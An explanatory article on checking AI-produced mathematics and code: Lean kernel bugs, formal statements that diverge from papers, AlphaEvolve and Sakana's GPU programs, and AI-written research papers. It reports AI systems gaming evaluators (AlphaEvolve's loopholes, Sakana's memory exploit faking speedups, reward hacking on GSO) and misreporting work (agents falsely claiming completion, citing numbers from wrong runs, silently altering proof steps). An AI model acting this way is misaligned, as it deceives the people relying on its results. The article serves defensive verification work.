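Some people proposed restricting the programming features that Kumar's code had used to reach the kernel. De Moura called this misguided. An attacker could avoid those features by writing the compiled files directly, so the kernel itself has to reject bad input from any source. The proposal would have added a large, complicated program to the trusted base, the set of things that must work correctly.

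### Looking for bugs on purpose

A second kernel protects well against accidental flaws, which are unlikely to get past both kernels. It protects less well against someone searching for a flaw that both miss, because that person needs only one such flaw, however rare, and enough time to find it.

Kumar's proof got through because its flaw fell into two gaps at once, much as a false claim could get past two proofreaders. Suppose one never reads footnotes and the other knows no Latin. Together they catch nearly every misprint, because few misprints fall in Latin footnotes. But an author who knows their habits and wants to slip in a false claim will put it in a Latin footnote.

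AI has made this kind of search much easier. Breitner recalls a short spike of bugs in 2026 in Lean's kernel, other Lean checkers and other proof assistants. Three days before Kumar's publication, Lean's developers had fixed a different kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that this bug mattered only if the proof's own code ran alongside the kernel, and in that setup there are more direct ways to cheat with hostile code anyway.

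After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers look for more bugs, using an AI specialised in cybersecurity. The first round found several programming mistakes in the official kernel, all of which nanoda caught. But the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), a release note of 21 August, describes a false proof from a later round that nanoda also accepted.

| Fix released in 2026 | Who found the bug | What other checkers did |
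|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | `comparator` was not affected |
| 28 July | Kumar, with AI assistance | A week-old nanoda accepted the false proof because of its own bug; lean4lean had the official kernel's bug |
| 21 August, comparing expressions | Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | nanoda rejected the false proofs |
| 21 August, recognising propositions | Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | nanoda accepted the false proof; lean4lean probably does not have the bug |
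| 21 August, counting references in memory | Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | nanoda was not affected |

The false proof that nanoda accepted in August relied on a single mistake that nanoda shared with the official kernel. In July, lean4lean had shared a mistake with the official kernel. Nobody could have predicted from the kernels' general design which pair would fail together, which is a good reason to run more than two.

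None of this casts much doubt on mathematics that people formalised in good faith. All three August bugs need a deliberately constructed input, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), so they matter mainly for proofs from untrusted sources, which include unreviewed proofs by an AI.

Lean's developers responded by making it easier to run many checkers and find bugs in them. Their online version of `comparator` now runs nanoda by default, and they follow nanoda's updates daily. A public collection called the Lean Kernel Arena has 36 checkers and includes tests based on the Collatz exploit. The developers are also simplifying Lean's logic to make checkers easier to write. Breitner regarded all this as secondary to verified checkers such as con-leche, which do not rely on different checkers having different bugs.

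A kernel's false acceptance can also be corrected. Anyone who has kept the export can run it through a repaired kernel in minutes, and the repaired kernel will reject the Collatz disproof and still accept a valid proof. An expert who approved a proof by reading it would have to reread it.

### Would an AI cheat unasked?

An AI agent that is rewarded whenever Lean accepts its proof gets the same reward for exploiting a bug as for finding a real argument. For a hard enough theorem, the bug may be easier to find. The August release note describes an OpenAI agent that turned one reported bug into two distinct exploits, so at least one agent can write such exploits when asked.

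It is less clear whether agents will do this without being told to. In December Breitner called the concern "theoretical", having seen only publicity stunts in which someone made an agent look sneaky. This is some evidence, since Breitner works on Lean and AI systems had by then written tens of millions of lines of Lean code. But some attempts may have gone unnoticed. People would immediately scrutinize a disproof of a famous conjecture, but they might miss an exploit buried among hundreds of thousands of lemmas in a proof of something everyone already believed. Since several up-to-date kernels can check even a very long proof within hours, there is little reason to rely on the agent's honesty.

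### OpenAI's 722 papers

Even a bug-free kernel confirms only the statement in the code, which may differ from the theorem in the paper. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers produced by an internal model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average effort at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result. OpenAI also shared Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and promised to add more.

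Some of the published counts are of papers, and others are of problems or theorems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) gives 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Buzzard estimated on the Xena blog, five weeks after the release, that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, which would be about 325 papers. Buzzard also wrote of 290 theorems with Lean code. Both figures can be right, because there are nearly twice as many papers as problems and several papers may belong to one theorem. OpenAI's plan to keep adding code could also explain part of the difference.

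For about 38 of those 290 theorems, or 13%, the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. Buzzard's impression is that the company published what it had while some of the formal versions were incomplete. If the share is the same for papers as for theorems, about two in five of the 722 papers have Lean code for their main result.

One of Buzzard's examples is a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. The paper covers the conjecture in full generality, but the main theorem in the Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard considers this corollary an impressive achievement, but not the headline result. TheHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, believes that the code for OpenAI's paper on the homotopy hypothesis, which connects topology with category theory, also doesn't prove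 that paper's headline result.

Partial coverage can still settle the main question. In December 2026 OpenAI posted six papers with a claimed disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), a public build report records that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which would be enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many counterexamples, and anyone relying on that claim has to examine the papers.

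OpenAI withdrew three of the October papers the day after their release. Retraction Watch reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code. Formalising the argument would have exposed the mistake, because Lean's kernel would have rejected any step that needed the wrong sign.

The withdrawals do not show that the papers with Lean code are more reliable, though. All three go back to one error, and about 55% of the papers had no code, so an error in a randomly chosen paper would more likely than not have been in one without code.

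### When the code and the written proof part ways

Formal code can state the right theorem without confirming the paper's argument. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that this happened with OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down, because the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one.

The reason is that an AI translating a written proof into Lean code succeeds as soon as Lean accepts a proof. Suppose people have stated the theorem correctly in Lean, but a step in the written proof is wrong. The AI can replace that step with one that works, without mentioning the change. The theorem is then true and the formal proof is sound, but the written proof still contains the error. This matters a lot to someone who wants to learn the paper's method and apply it elsewhere, though not to someone who only wants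 to use the theorem.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI can faithfully translate every mathematical text into formal code. Mathematical prose is often ambiguous, and a faithful translation has to resolve the ambiguities. Doing this for every possible text is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, which no program can do in all cases. The result applies only to a method that must never fail. It does not prevent a specialist from working out what a particular theorem means, just as programmers can often tell that a particular program will stop.

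### How to misstate Fermat's Last Theorem

Buzzard shows how easily a formal statement can go wrong with a line of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. With different letters, it amounts to this:

`∀ x y z n : ℕ, n > 2 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n`

In words, for all natural numbers *x*, *y*, *z* and *n*, if *n* is greater than 2, then *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ does not equal *z*ⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Adding the condition that *x*, *y* and *z* are greater than 0 fixes it.

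This mistake is fairly harmless, because any attempt to prove a false statement will fail. An error that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous. Suppose the author's repair also assumes that *z* is smaller than *x*. Then *z*ⁿ is smaller than *x*ⁿ, so it cannot equal *x*ⁿ plus another positive number. That takes a line or two to prove. The kernel would rightly accept the proof, and a careless reader might think the code established Fermat's Last Theorem.

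A mathematician who knows Lean can easily spot both errors because everything relevant is in one line, but often the relevant information is spread across many definitions. The classification of finite simple groups is an example. These groups are the building blocks of finite symmetry, roughly as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers, and the classification theorem states that each one belongs to a known infinite family or is one of 26 exceptions. The formal statement that the company Axiom proved is only five lines long, but it uses names such as "simple group" and the names of the exceptions, and the meaning of each name depends entirely on its definition. Those definitions use further names with their own definitions, and so on down to Mathlib.

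Most of the 26 exceptions are not in Mathlib. Axiom's statement therefore relies on the AI-generated library Tau Ceti, from which it imports more than 250,000 lines in over 900 files. Checking just the roughly 5,600 crucial lines, at a minute each, would take 93 hours, or more than two working weeks. The statement of the Hodge conjecture would take even longer to check.

The kernel can't help with this reading. It can check that a definition is well formed, but not that it describes the group mathematicians call the Monster. The Lean Language Reference similarly says that the blue ticks beside a finished proof in the editor are meaningful only to someone who believes that the formal statement matches its intended meaning and who trusts the libraries it imports.

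People can test a definition without reading all of it by deriving facts from it that they already know. For example, the smallest of the 26 exceptions has 7,920 elements, and a botched definition would probably not produce a group of exactly that size. Researchers have also applied this idea to whole statements. *What Has Actually Been Proved?*, a paper on a tool called LeanTrail, mentions a measure that scores a formal statement by testing its consequences.

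LeanTrail helps a reader find the right thing to check. Ordinary software extracts the statements from the paper and the code, picks out a few Lean theorems that might match each statement in the paper, and traces whether their proofs are complete, including everything they depend on (*What Has Actually Been Proved?*, 2026). A language model then judges only whether a theorem on that short list means the same as the one in the paper. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) gives a language model a broader task in its audit prompt, which is to compare each formal statement with the published paper and look for subtle errors, including in the definitions.

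Such audits can help human readers find suspicious lines, but they are second opinions rather than recomputation checks. If one language model misreads an ambiguous definition while writing the code, another may misread it the same way while auditing.

### Is a successful proof evidence of a correct statement?

Buzzard argues that if no human has carefully checked the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, by far the strongest evidence that it is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. This is because a mistake in stating a hard theorem usually makes the statement false, and so impossible to prove.

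This reasoning works well for many possible errors in the classification. If the library defined one of the 26 exceptions wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list. That group would be a counterexample to the theorem, so no valid proof could exist. But the reasoning covers only errors that make the list too short. If a faulty definition let extra groups onto the list, the theorem would still be true and might be easier to prove.

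An AI's proof passed despite an error of this kind as early as 2022, when OpenAI published formal proofs of school competition problems. Student contractors had written the formal statements, and in one of them, a line that should have defined a function *g* gave a second formula for the function *f* instead. A reader, Bolton Bailey, noticed the typo. Polu (2022), replying for OpenAI, acknowledged that it made the problem much easier, though the proof remained valid for the statement as written.

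*Paper2Lean* (2026) provides a larger test. Its system translated 20 mathematics papers into Lean, producing 494 items, all with complete proofs. Four experts in mathematical optimisation then compared the Lean statements with the papers. They judged 473 (95.7%) faithful and found discrepancies in the other 21, all of which had passed Lean's check.

The papers contained about 25 statements on average. With a success rate of 95.7% per statement, only about a third of the papers would have had no discrepancies if these had fallen at random. In practice errors probably cluster, which would leave more papers without any.

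The system could revise a statement while trying to prove it, which may have made such discrepancies more likely. When a proof attempt gets stuck, adding an assumption can make the statement easier to prove, and the reviewers looked for added assumptions that the paper did not support. A proof is much better evidence for the paper's claim if the formal statement was fixed beforehand than if it was adjusted until a proof worked. This is why The Lean Language Reference tells users of `comparator` to write the challenge file in a trusted environment.

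The difficulty of the theorem also matters, in a counterintuitive way. In an invented example, an AI receives 100 formal statements of mathematical problems. Eighty are correct, but slips have made 15 false and 5 far too easy. If the AI can prove every true statement, it produces 85 proofs, and 5 of them, or about 6%, are for the wrong theorem. That is a big improvement on the 20% of statements that were wrong.

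If the problems are so hard that the AI can prove only 8 of the 80 correct statements, but it still proves the 5 easy wrong ones, then 5 of its 13 proofs (38%) are for the wrong theorem. That is nearly twice the original share of wrong statements. A successful proof is therefore weakest as evidence when the problem is famous, open and very difficult, unless someone has checked the statement separately.

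A long proof can restore some confidence, because an accidentally easy statement tends to have a suspiciously short one. If twenty lines appear to solve a problem that has defeated mathematicians for decades, they probably prove something else. An earlier proof of the same theorem can also help. Mathematicians had already proved the classification theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem, so an AI that claims to have formalised them is more likely to have succeeded than one that claims to have solved an open problem.

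### An appeal to authority?

Friedman complains that believing Lean's verdicts is an appeal to authority, and this complaint applies even when the formal statement is the right one. Proofs and Prompts borrows from the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes the idea that deduction is a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who concedes only when forced to. Lean automates the sceptic's role, but Friedman finds its certificate an unsatisfying substitute for a human sceptic. He is also troubled that people treated OpenAI's problems as solved on the day of the release, before mathematicians had a chance to examine the solutions.

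Trusting an expert's bare assurance means accepting a claim because of who made it, with no reasoning to inspect, whereas someone who doubts a Lean proof can run it again on a different computer, with a kernel that other people wrote. The official kernel and the best-known independent one both accepted Kumar's disproof, but it lasted only three days because Gopinathan could inspect the code and find the fault.

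Friedman's charge is fairer when nobody has done the checking. Buzzard points out that people have not yet worked through the four questions for many of OpenAI's papers, although nothing stops them and Buzzard has no reason to expect any failures. Until someone does, a reader who calls one of these theorems "checked in Lean" is relying on OpenAI's word for what the code proves. Even afterwards, most readers will rely on the few who ran the checks, just as mathematicians have long relied on one another when citing theorems whose proofs they have not read.

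Friedman's kind of scepticism also helps with the work that the kernel cannot do. His essay takes an example from the mathematician David Bessis, the claim that a straight line can meet a circle in at most two points. Anyone who tries to refute the claim by picturing a third point soon sees why it is true. The same habit works on formal statements. A reader who tries to refute the false version of Fermat's Last Theorem by first setting *x*, *y* and *z* to 0 finds the mistake immediately.

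## A multiplication algorithm and a set of GPU programs: checking answers by running them

Some answers are easy to test without a proof or any other record of the reasoning behind them. A locksmith, for example, can test a new key by trying it in the lock. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, an AI system that looks for such answers by proposing and testing many candidates.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which language models suggest changes to a program. The user supplies an evaluator, which is code that scores candidate programs. AlphaEvolve runs each changed program, scores the result with the evaluator, and uses the best programs as the starting point for further changes. The language models can make many bad suggestions without doing any harm, but only if the evaluator gives those suggestions low scores so that they drop out.

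AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices, which are square grids of numbers, using 48 multiplications. The previous method took 49.

### Checking Strassen's method by hand

The 49 comes from a method for 2 × 2 matrices that Volker Strassen published in 1969. Each entry in the product of two matrices, A and B, combines a row of A with a column of B. The top-right entry, for example, is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, where a₁₂ means the entry in row 1 and column 2 of A. Each of the four entries takes two multiplications, so the ordinary method takes eight.

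Strassen needed only seven, because he multiplied sums and differences of entries and used some of the results more than once. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, list all seven products. The top-right entry is the sum of two of them:

p₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)

p₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂

To check this, multiply out the brackets and add:

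p₁ + p₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂

The two middle terms cancel, which leaves the right answer. If Strassen had written a plus sign in p₁ by mistake, the sum would have contained an extra 2a₁₁b₂₂, and the check would have failed.

A computer does the same check by counting. There are 16 ways to pair an entry of A with an entry of B. In the formula for the top-right entry of the product, a₁₁b₁₂ and a₁₂b₂₂ must each appear exactly once, and the other 14 pairs must cancel or never appear. That makes 16 equations for each entry of the product and 64 for all four.

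These equations cover every possible pair of 2 × 2 matrices. Testing the method on particular numbers gives weaker evidence, because a faulty formula can still give the right answer for some of them. For example, the version with the wrong sign works whenever b₂₂ is 0.

### 48 multiplications and 4,096 equations

Strassen's method multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices by treating each as a 2 × 2 matrix whose entries are 2 × 2 matrices. This takes seven multiplications of the smaller matrices, and each of those multiplications takes seven multiplications of numbers. The total is 49, compared with 64 for the ordinary method.

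The saving of one multiplication compounds when the method repeatedly divides a large matrix into blocks. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, five rounds of the 48-multiplication method take about 10% fewer multiplications than the equivalent rounds of Strassen's.

AlphaEvolve's method is a list of coefficients. Each of its 48 products is a weighted sum of the 16 entries of A times a weighted sum of the 16 entries of B, and each of the 16 entries of the answer is a weighted sum of the 48 products. The list therefore has 48 × (16 + 16 + 16) = 2,304 coefficients, many of which may be 0. Some are complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part.

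The check works as it does for Strassen's method. There is one equation for each combination of the 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of entries with the 16 entries in the answer, or 4,096 in total. In 64 of them the coefficients must combine to give exactly 1, and in the other 4,032 exactly 0. A laptop can test them all in a moment. If the list passes, it is correct, so nobody has to understand how AlphaEvolve found it.

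The equations have to hold exactly, because an approximate solution does not show that an exact one exists. For example, no numbers satisfy both *x*² = 0 and *xy* = 1, but *x* = 0.001 and *y* = 1,000 satisfy the second equation and miss the first by a millionth. Novikov and colleagues therefore had the evaluator round every coefficient to the nearest integer or half-integer. Computers can store such numbers exactly, so rounding error cannot make a wrong solution look correct. Google DeepMind also published the coefficients, so anyone can repeat the check.

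### The record since 2025

The equations show that the method works, but not that it was new or that nobody can do better. Finding out who came first requires reading the literature. Novikov and colleagues note that some methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but people could not apply them repeatedly to larger matrices. An earlier AI system had found a method with 47 multiplications for arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1. Dumas and colleagues also mention that a similar result was announced before AlphaEvolve's.

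Researchers have since improved the method without reducing the number of multiplications. Dumas and colleagues converted AlphaEvolve's coefficients into an equivalent list of ordinary fractions, so the method no longer needs complex numbers. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) gives a version with smaller rounding errors. In September, *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) presented a version that takes 48 multiplications and only 204 other operations, such as additions.

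Exact checking is also possible when a computation uses numbers that a computer can only approximate. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) concerns how quickly the work of multiplying matrices must grow as they get larger. AlphaEvolve improved a program that searches for a better limit on this growth, but the search uses approximate decimals, and the formulas contain logarithms, which a computer cannot write out in full. The researchers therefore converted the result to exact fractions and replaced each logarithm with a fraction rounded in the direction that could not make the limit look better than it is. If the limit still holds after these changes, rounding cannot have produced it. When the paper appeared, the researchers were still preparing to release the code for this check.

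### Sixty-seven problems

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. Most of the problems asked for an object that does well on some measure, such as a tight packing of hexagons or the largest sofa that can get around a corner. Setting up a problem usually took a few hours at most. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known answer in 23 cases and matched it in 36, which leaves 8 where it fell short.

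The researchers also reported a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. This happened on the first problem they tried, a search for a mathematical function with certain properties. The evaluator had to estimate areas under curves, and AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a wildly irregular function whose values at the points the evaluator checked produced a wrong estimate and an impossibly high score. The researchers wrote that if they tried again, they would allow only functions made of flat steps of fixed width, which had worked well on similar problems.

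Another mistake was in the scoring rule. The problem is to find the fewest triangles that a network of points joined by lines can contain when a given share of the possible lines is present. Mathematicians already knew the answer, which forms a curve made of arches. AlphaEvolve had to propose 100 networks, each giving one point on a chart. The evaluator joined the points on the chart with straight lines and measured the area underneath, counting a smaller area as better.

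But a straight line between the two ends of an arch passes below the arch, through values that no network can have. AlphaEvolve placed its points to exploit this, and got an area smaller than the true minimum. The researchers replaced the straight lines with an estimate that is never lower than the true curve, and AlphaEvolve then converged on the correct answer.

They noticed this mistake because the score was better than a proven optimum. On an open problem, they would have had no known optimum for comparison, and the same score could have passed for a discovery. Testing an evaluator on problems with known answers can catch such mistakes with little effort.

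A surprisingly good or bad score can also mean that the researchers are wrong. In a problem about polynomials, they expected AlphaEvolve to confirm their description of which inequalities always hold. Its results did not match that description, and they realised they had overlooked one of the problem's conditions. They proposed two new inequalities based on AlphaEvolve's examples, and another mathematician later proved both.

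### Closing the loopholes

In a blog post reproduced in neonvagabond.xyz's *math discovery at scale*, Tao describes AlphaEvolve as extremely good at finding such exploits. In one of his examples, AlphaEvolve searched for a polygon in which every corner is the same distance from four other corners. The first evaluator accepted distances that were only approximately equal. With a stricter score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every corner is the same distance from three others, but never four.

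The researchers used similar safeguards for other problems:

| What AlphaEvolve had to find | How a bad answer could score well | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| A polygon in which every corner has four others at equal distance | Some corners are extremely close together or far apart | Make the penalty larger when the shortest side is short |
| Seven or more equally wide, endless cylinders that all touch one another | Nearly parallel cylinders exploit rounding errors | Require every contact to lie inside a fixed cube |
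| A set of points that contains no large convex polygon | Points are so close together, or so nearly in line, that rounding errors matter | Reject such sets outright |
| Points and lines that meet as often as possible | Rounding makes it impossible to tell whether a point is exactly on a line | Use only whole-number points and lines defined by fractions |

The last of these safeguards excludes some arrangements of points and lines, because they do not fit on a whole-number grid. Exact arithmetic can also be slow. For one problem in analysis, the researchers compared a fast evaluator that used approximate decimals with a slower, more reliable one that used fractions. A sensible compromise is to search with a fast evaluator and check the best result with a strict one. If the fast evaluator has a loophole, the search may waste time exploiting it, but the strict check will reject the result.

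Approximate answers can be useful if someone proves that an exact answer lies nearby. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. Computer arithmetic could not rule out tiny overlaps between them. The researchers reduced the total overlap to below about 10⁻²⁰, which was small enough that they could prove an exact arrangement lies nearby.

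They were equally careful with a three-dimensional version of the sofa problem, in which the sofa has to get around two corners. They estimated the volume of AlphaEvolve's sofa at 1.84. They also showed that it was at least 1.81 by counting only the small cells of space that provably stayed inside the corridor the whole way. Even this lower bound is more than the roughly 1.77 they had estimated for the better of two earlier designs.

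Running code can test only finitely many cases, so it cannot prove a claim about infinitely many. Some of AlphaEvolve's programs built sets of points that seemed to work for an infinite family of primes. The researchers used another AI system, Deep Think, to derive a formula for the size of each set, and compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes. In one three-dimensional case, a third system turned the argument into a formal Lean proof. The four-dimensional case had no exact formula to compare, and its proof was too difficult for the third system, so the researchers had to check the proof by hand.

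Even a correct calculation can suggest the wrong general rule. In a problem about sums and products, AlphaEvolve's sets appeared to beat a known growth rate for primes of around a billion. The researchers concluded that the advantage appeared only because the numbers were relatively small and would vanish as they grew.

### Sakana's GPU programs

Evaluators are harder to design correctly when the answer is a program scored on its speed. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which writes programs for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing for AI. Engineers call these programs kernels, but they are unrelated to the kernels of proof assistants.

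Import AI (2025) reported Sakana's claim that its programs ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard versions in PyTorch, a widely used software library. Lange and colleagues at Sakana released the best programs and a dataset of all the programs the system had found, so outsiders could test them.

They did so within days. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up*, a repost of a news story, reports that one user measured a threefold slowdown instead of a speedup. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI attributed the false result to a subtle bug in the code.

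Sakana then published a correction, which *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* quotes. The system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that sometimes let it avoid the check for correct output. The company apologised, strengthened the evaluation code and promised to revise its paper.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* shows how a memory exploit can work. KernelBench is a set of GPU programming tasks that Sakana had used. Such a test computes the right answer with a trusted program, runs the new program and compares the two outputs. If the computer reuses the memory that held the right answer for the new program's output, a program that does nothing will leave that answer in place, and the test will read it as the program's own. The program then appears to be both correct and extremely fast. Other programs in Stanford's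 list contain new GPU code but call an existing routine instead of running it.

Sakana's researchers followed up with a benchmark called robust-kbench. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) reports that some programs passed KernelBench's checks with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. Robust-kbench has stricter tests and can test the calculations a neural network needs during training as well as those that produce its output.

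A simple calculation can expose some false claims before anyone runs the code. Suppose a program has to read 3 gigabytes of data, and the GPU can read 3,000 gigabytes a second. The program needs at least a thousandth of a second to finish. If the reported time is a tenth of that, the program skipped some of the work or the time was measured incorrectly.

### Why speed is harder to check

A speedup is a ratio of two measurements, so it can change even if the new program stays the same. If the new program takes 2 milliseconds and the standard version takes 3, the new program is 1.5 times as fast. If a library update then cuts the standard version's time to 1.8 milliseconds, the new program is slower. Both results are correct, but they compare the new program with different versions of the library.

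This makes old claims difficult to recheck. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared its programs on 59 tasks with programs from Sakana's archive of about 30,000. The two projects used different versions of PyTorch and timed their programs differently. Sakana averaged the elapsed time over 2,000 runs, whereas the newer study used a profiling tool that measures the time the GPU program itself takes.

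For each task, the study took the fastest of Sakana's programs listed as correct, inspected it for cheating, and moved on to the next fastest if it failed. It then used Sakana's reported speedups without rerunning the programs. This was a reasonable way to remove obvious fakes, but the comparison still depends on Sakana's measurements.

Correctness is also harder to establish for GPU programs than for the 48-multiplication method. Tests usually run a program on sample inputs and accept small rounding differences, so a program can pass and still fail on other inputs. The 4,096 equations for the multiplication method cover all inputs and must hold exactly.

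AlphaEvolve produced results of both kinds. In the same announcement as the 48-multiplication method, Google DeepMind (2025) reported a speedup of up to 32.5% for FlashAttention, a GPU program that many language models use. Anyone with a laptop can check the multiplication method, and the result will be the same in 50 years. Checking the speedup requires the program, a suitable GPU, and the same software and inputs, and the measured speedup may still differ slightly.

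### Exploits that nobody asked for

Breitner considered unprompted cheating a theoretical concern in Lean, but AlphaEvolve and Sakana's system have already cheated their evaluation code without being told to. This probably happened because flaws in newly written evaluation code are much easier to find than flaws in a proof kernel that experts have examined for years.

*hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* describes the same problem in other AI models, which exploited the test setup in GSO, a benchmark in which they have to make real software run faster. The models cheated even though the tasks, while difficult, could be solved honestly.

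*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a large 2026 study, looked for the same behaviour in thousands of attempts by three leading models to speed up GPU programs and other algorithms. The researchers kept a separate set of realistic tasks hidden for judging the code, so they could see when an agent had raised its score without improving the code. Hidden tasks are good at catching programs that work only on the inputs the agent has seen. They help less with a mistake like Sakana's if they use the same faulty evaluation code.

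## 135 research papers written by AI agents: tracing and re-running the numbers

A research paper can't be run and scored the way AlphaEvolve's evaluators ran and scored candidate programs. Its claims are sentences about experiments, so a reader who wants to check them first has to work out which run produced each number. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, made this possible on a large scale by having nine AI agents write 15 papers each and submit their code and logs with them.

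Each agent had to write a follow-up to each of 15 existing papers, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. For each paper, one of its authors, usually a current or former scientist at a US national laboratory, proposed a direction that nobody had published and set the standard a good follow-up would have to meet. One direction was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. All the studies ran entirely on computers, so the agents didn't need a laboratory.

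The agents had the original paper, its code and data, internet access, suitable hardware and no time limit. When an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it for up to five rounds so that it could review and improve its work.

### Three conditions and an AI judge

A submission had to meet three conditions. Integrity meant the work contained no fabrication or unverifiable claims. For example, every number in the paper had to trace to an entry in the logs. Completeness meant the agent handed in everything the task required, such as a plan timestamped before the evaluation. Sufficiency meant the work met the scientist's standard.

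Lee and colleagues broke each condition down into specific questions and told the agents the requirements in advance. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, answered the questions four times for each submission. A submission passed a question if at least three of the four answers were passes, and it met a condition only if it passed every question under it.

Grading took about 63 hours, or 28 minutes per submission, compared with 1,943 hours to produce the papers. To test the judge, the researchers gave the scientists anonymous AI-written follow-ups to their own papers and collected their criticisms. The judge's verdicts matched all 41 criticisms about whether a paper had achieved its goal, and roughly four in five of the major weaknesses its questions covered. But the researchers didn't ask the scientists to trace numbers to logs, so this test supports the judge's scientific verdicts more than its verdicts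 on integrity.

### No paper passed

None of the 135 submissions met all three conditions. None fully met the scientist's standard, only one was complete, and 114 failed on integrity. The 21 that passed on integrity came from three agents: GPT-6 Astra (11), GPT-5.6 Sol (6) and Claude Opus 5.5 (4).

The grading was strict, because a submission had to pass every one of its roughly 18 integrity questions. GPT-6 Astra passed 97.8% of the questions. If its failures had been scattered at random, about 67% of its submissions would have passed. The actual figure was 73%. Strictness does not explain why the six weakest agents had no passing submissions, because they still had none when Lee and colleagues lowered the threshold to 90% of the questions.

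The most common integrity failure was a mismatch between the paper and the code, which the judge found in 90 submissions. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent falsely claimed to have completed some of the work. Many submissions had several of these problems. Only two presented results as computed when the agent had typed them into the code.

Individual failures were often mundane. Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who re-analysed the judge's verdicts, mention a paper that reports 400 rounds of training where the logs show 320, and another that reports ten repetitions where the agent ran nine. In both cases, the agent did something close to what it described.

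The agents had many chances to find such errors, but their checks were too lenient. Lee and colleagues inspected the records of 64 submissions and found this problem in 58. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned a series of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had finished. This program took its list of experiments from the launcher instead of the plan, so it reported that all 41 on that list were complete.

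### The right number from the wrong run

To test whether the agents had made up their results, Alfaqeeh and colleagues took 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and searched by hand for the source of each one. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors rather than results. Of the other 211, 158 matched a recorded result for the quantity the paper described, and 53 did not.

But 47 of these 53 numbers did appear in the agent's files, under a different experiment, metric or run. For example, one paper reported a score of 0.9992 for its new method, but that score came from the baseline, the existing method used for comparison. The other six did not appear at all, and some of those came from earlier literature or from calculations that the agent had probably not saved. Easily traceable results were overrepresented in the sample. After correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate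 that about four in five unsupported numbers have a wrong source rather than no source.

An invented example shows why this kind of error is hard to catch. Suppose an agent is comparing a new method with an older one. Training involves random choices, which depend on a starting number called the seed, so running the same program with the same seed should give the same result. The agent planned to use seed 2, and its paper reports an accuracy of 0.91 for the new method with that seed. The logs show this:

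| Run | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| New method, seed 1 | 0.91 |
| New method, seed 2 | 0.86 |
| Older method, seed 2 | 0.88 |

The number 0.91 appears in the logs, and re-running the program that produced it gives 0.91 again. But the paper's claim is about seed 2, and with that seed the new method did worse than the old one. To discover this, a checker has to start from the sentence in the paper, find the run it describes, and then compare the numbers.

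In the study by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, a simple search of the agent's files for each value accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers. When the researchers slightly changed the last digits of reported results, making them certain to be wrong, 88% of the altered values still had a match. An agent's files can contain thousands of values, so almost any number will match one of them.

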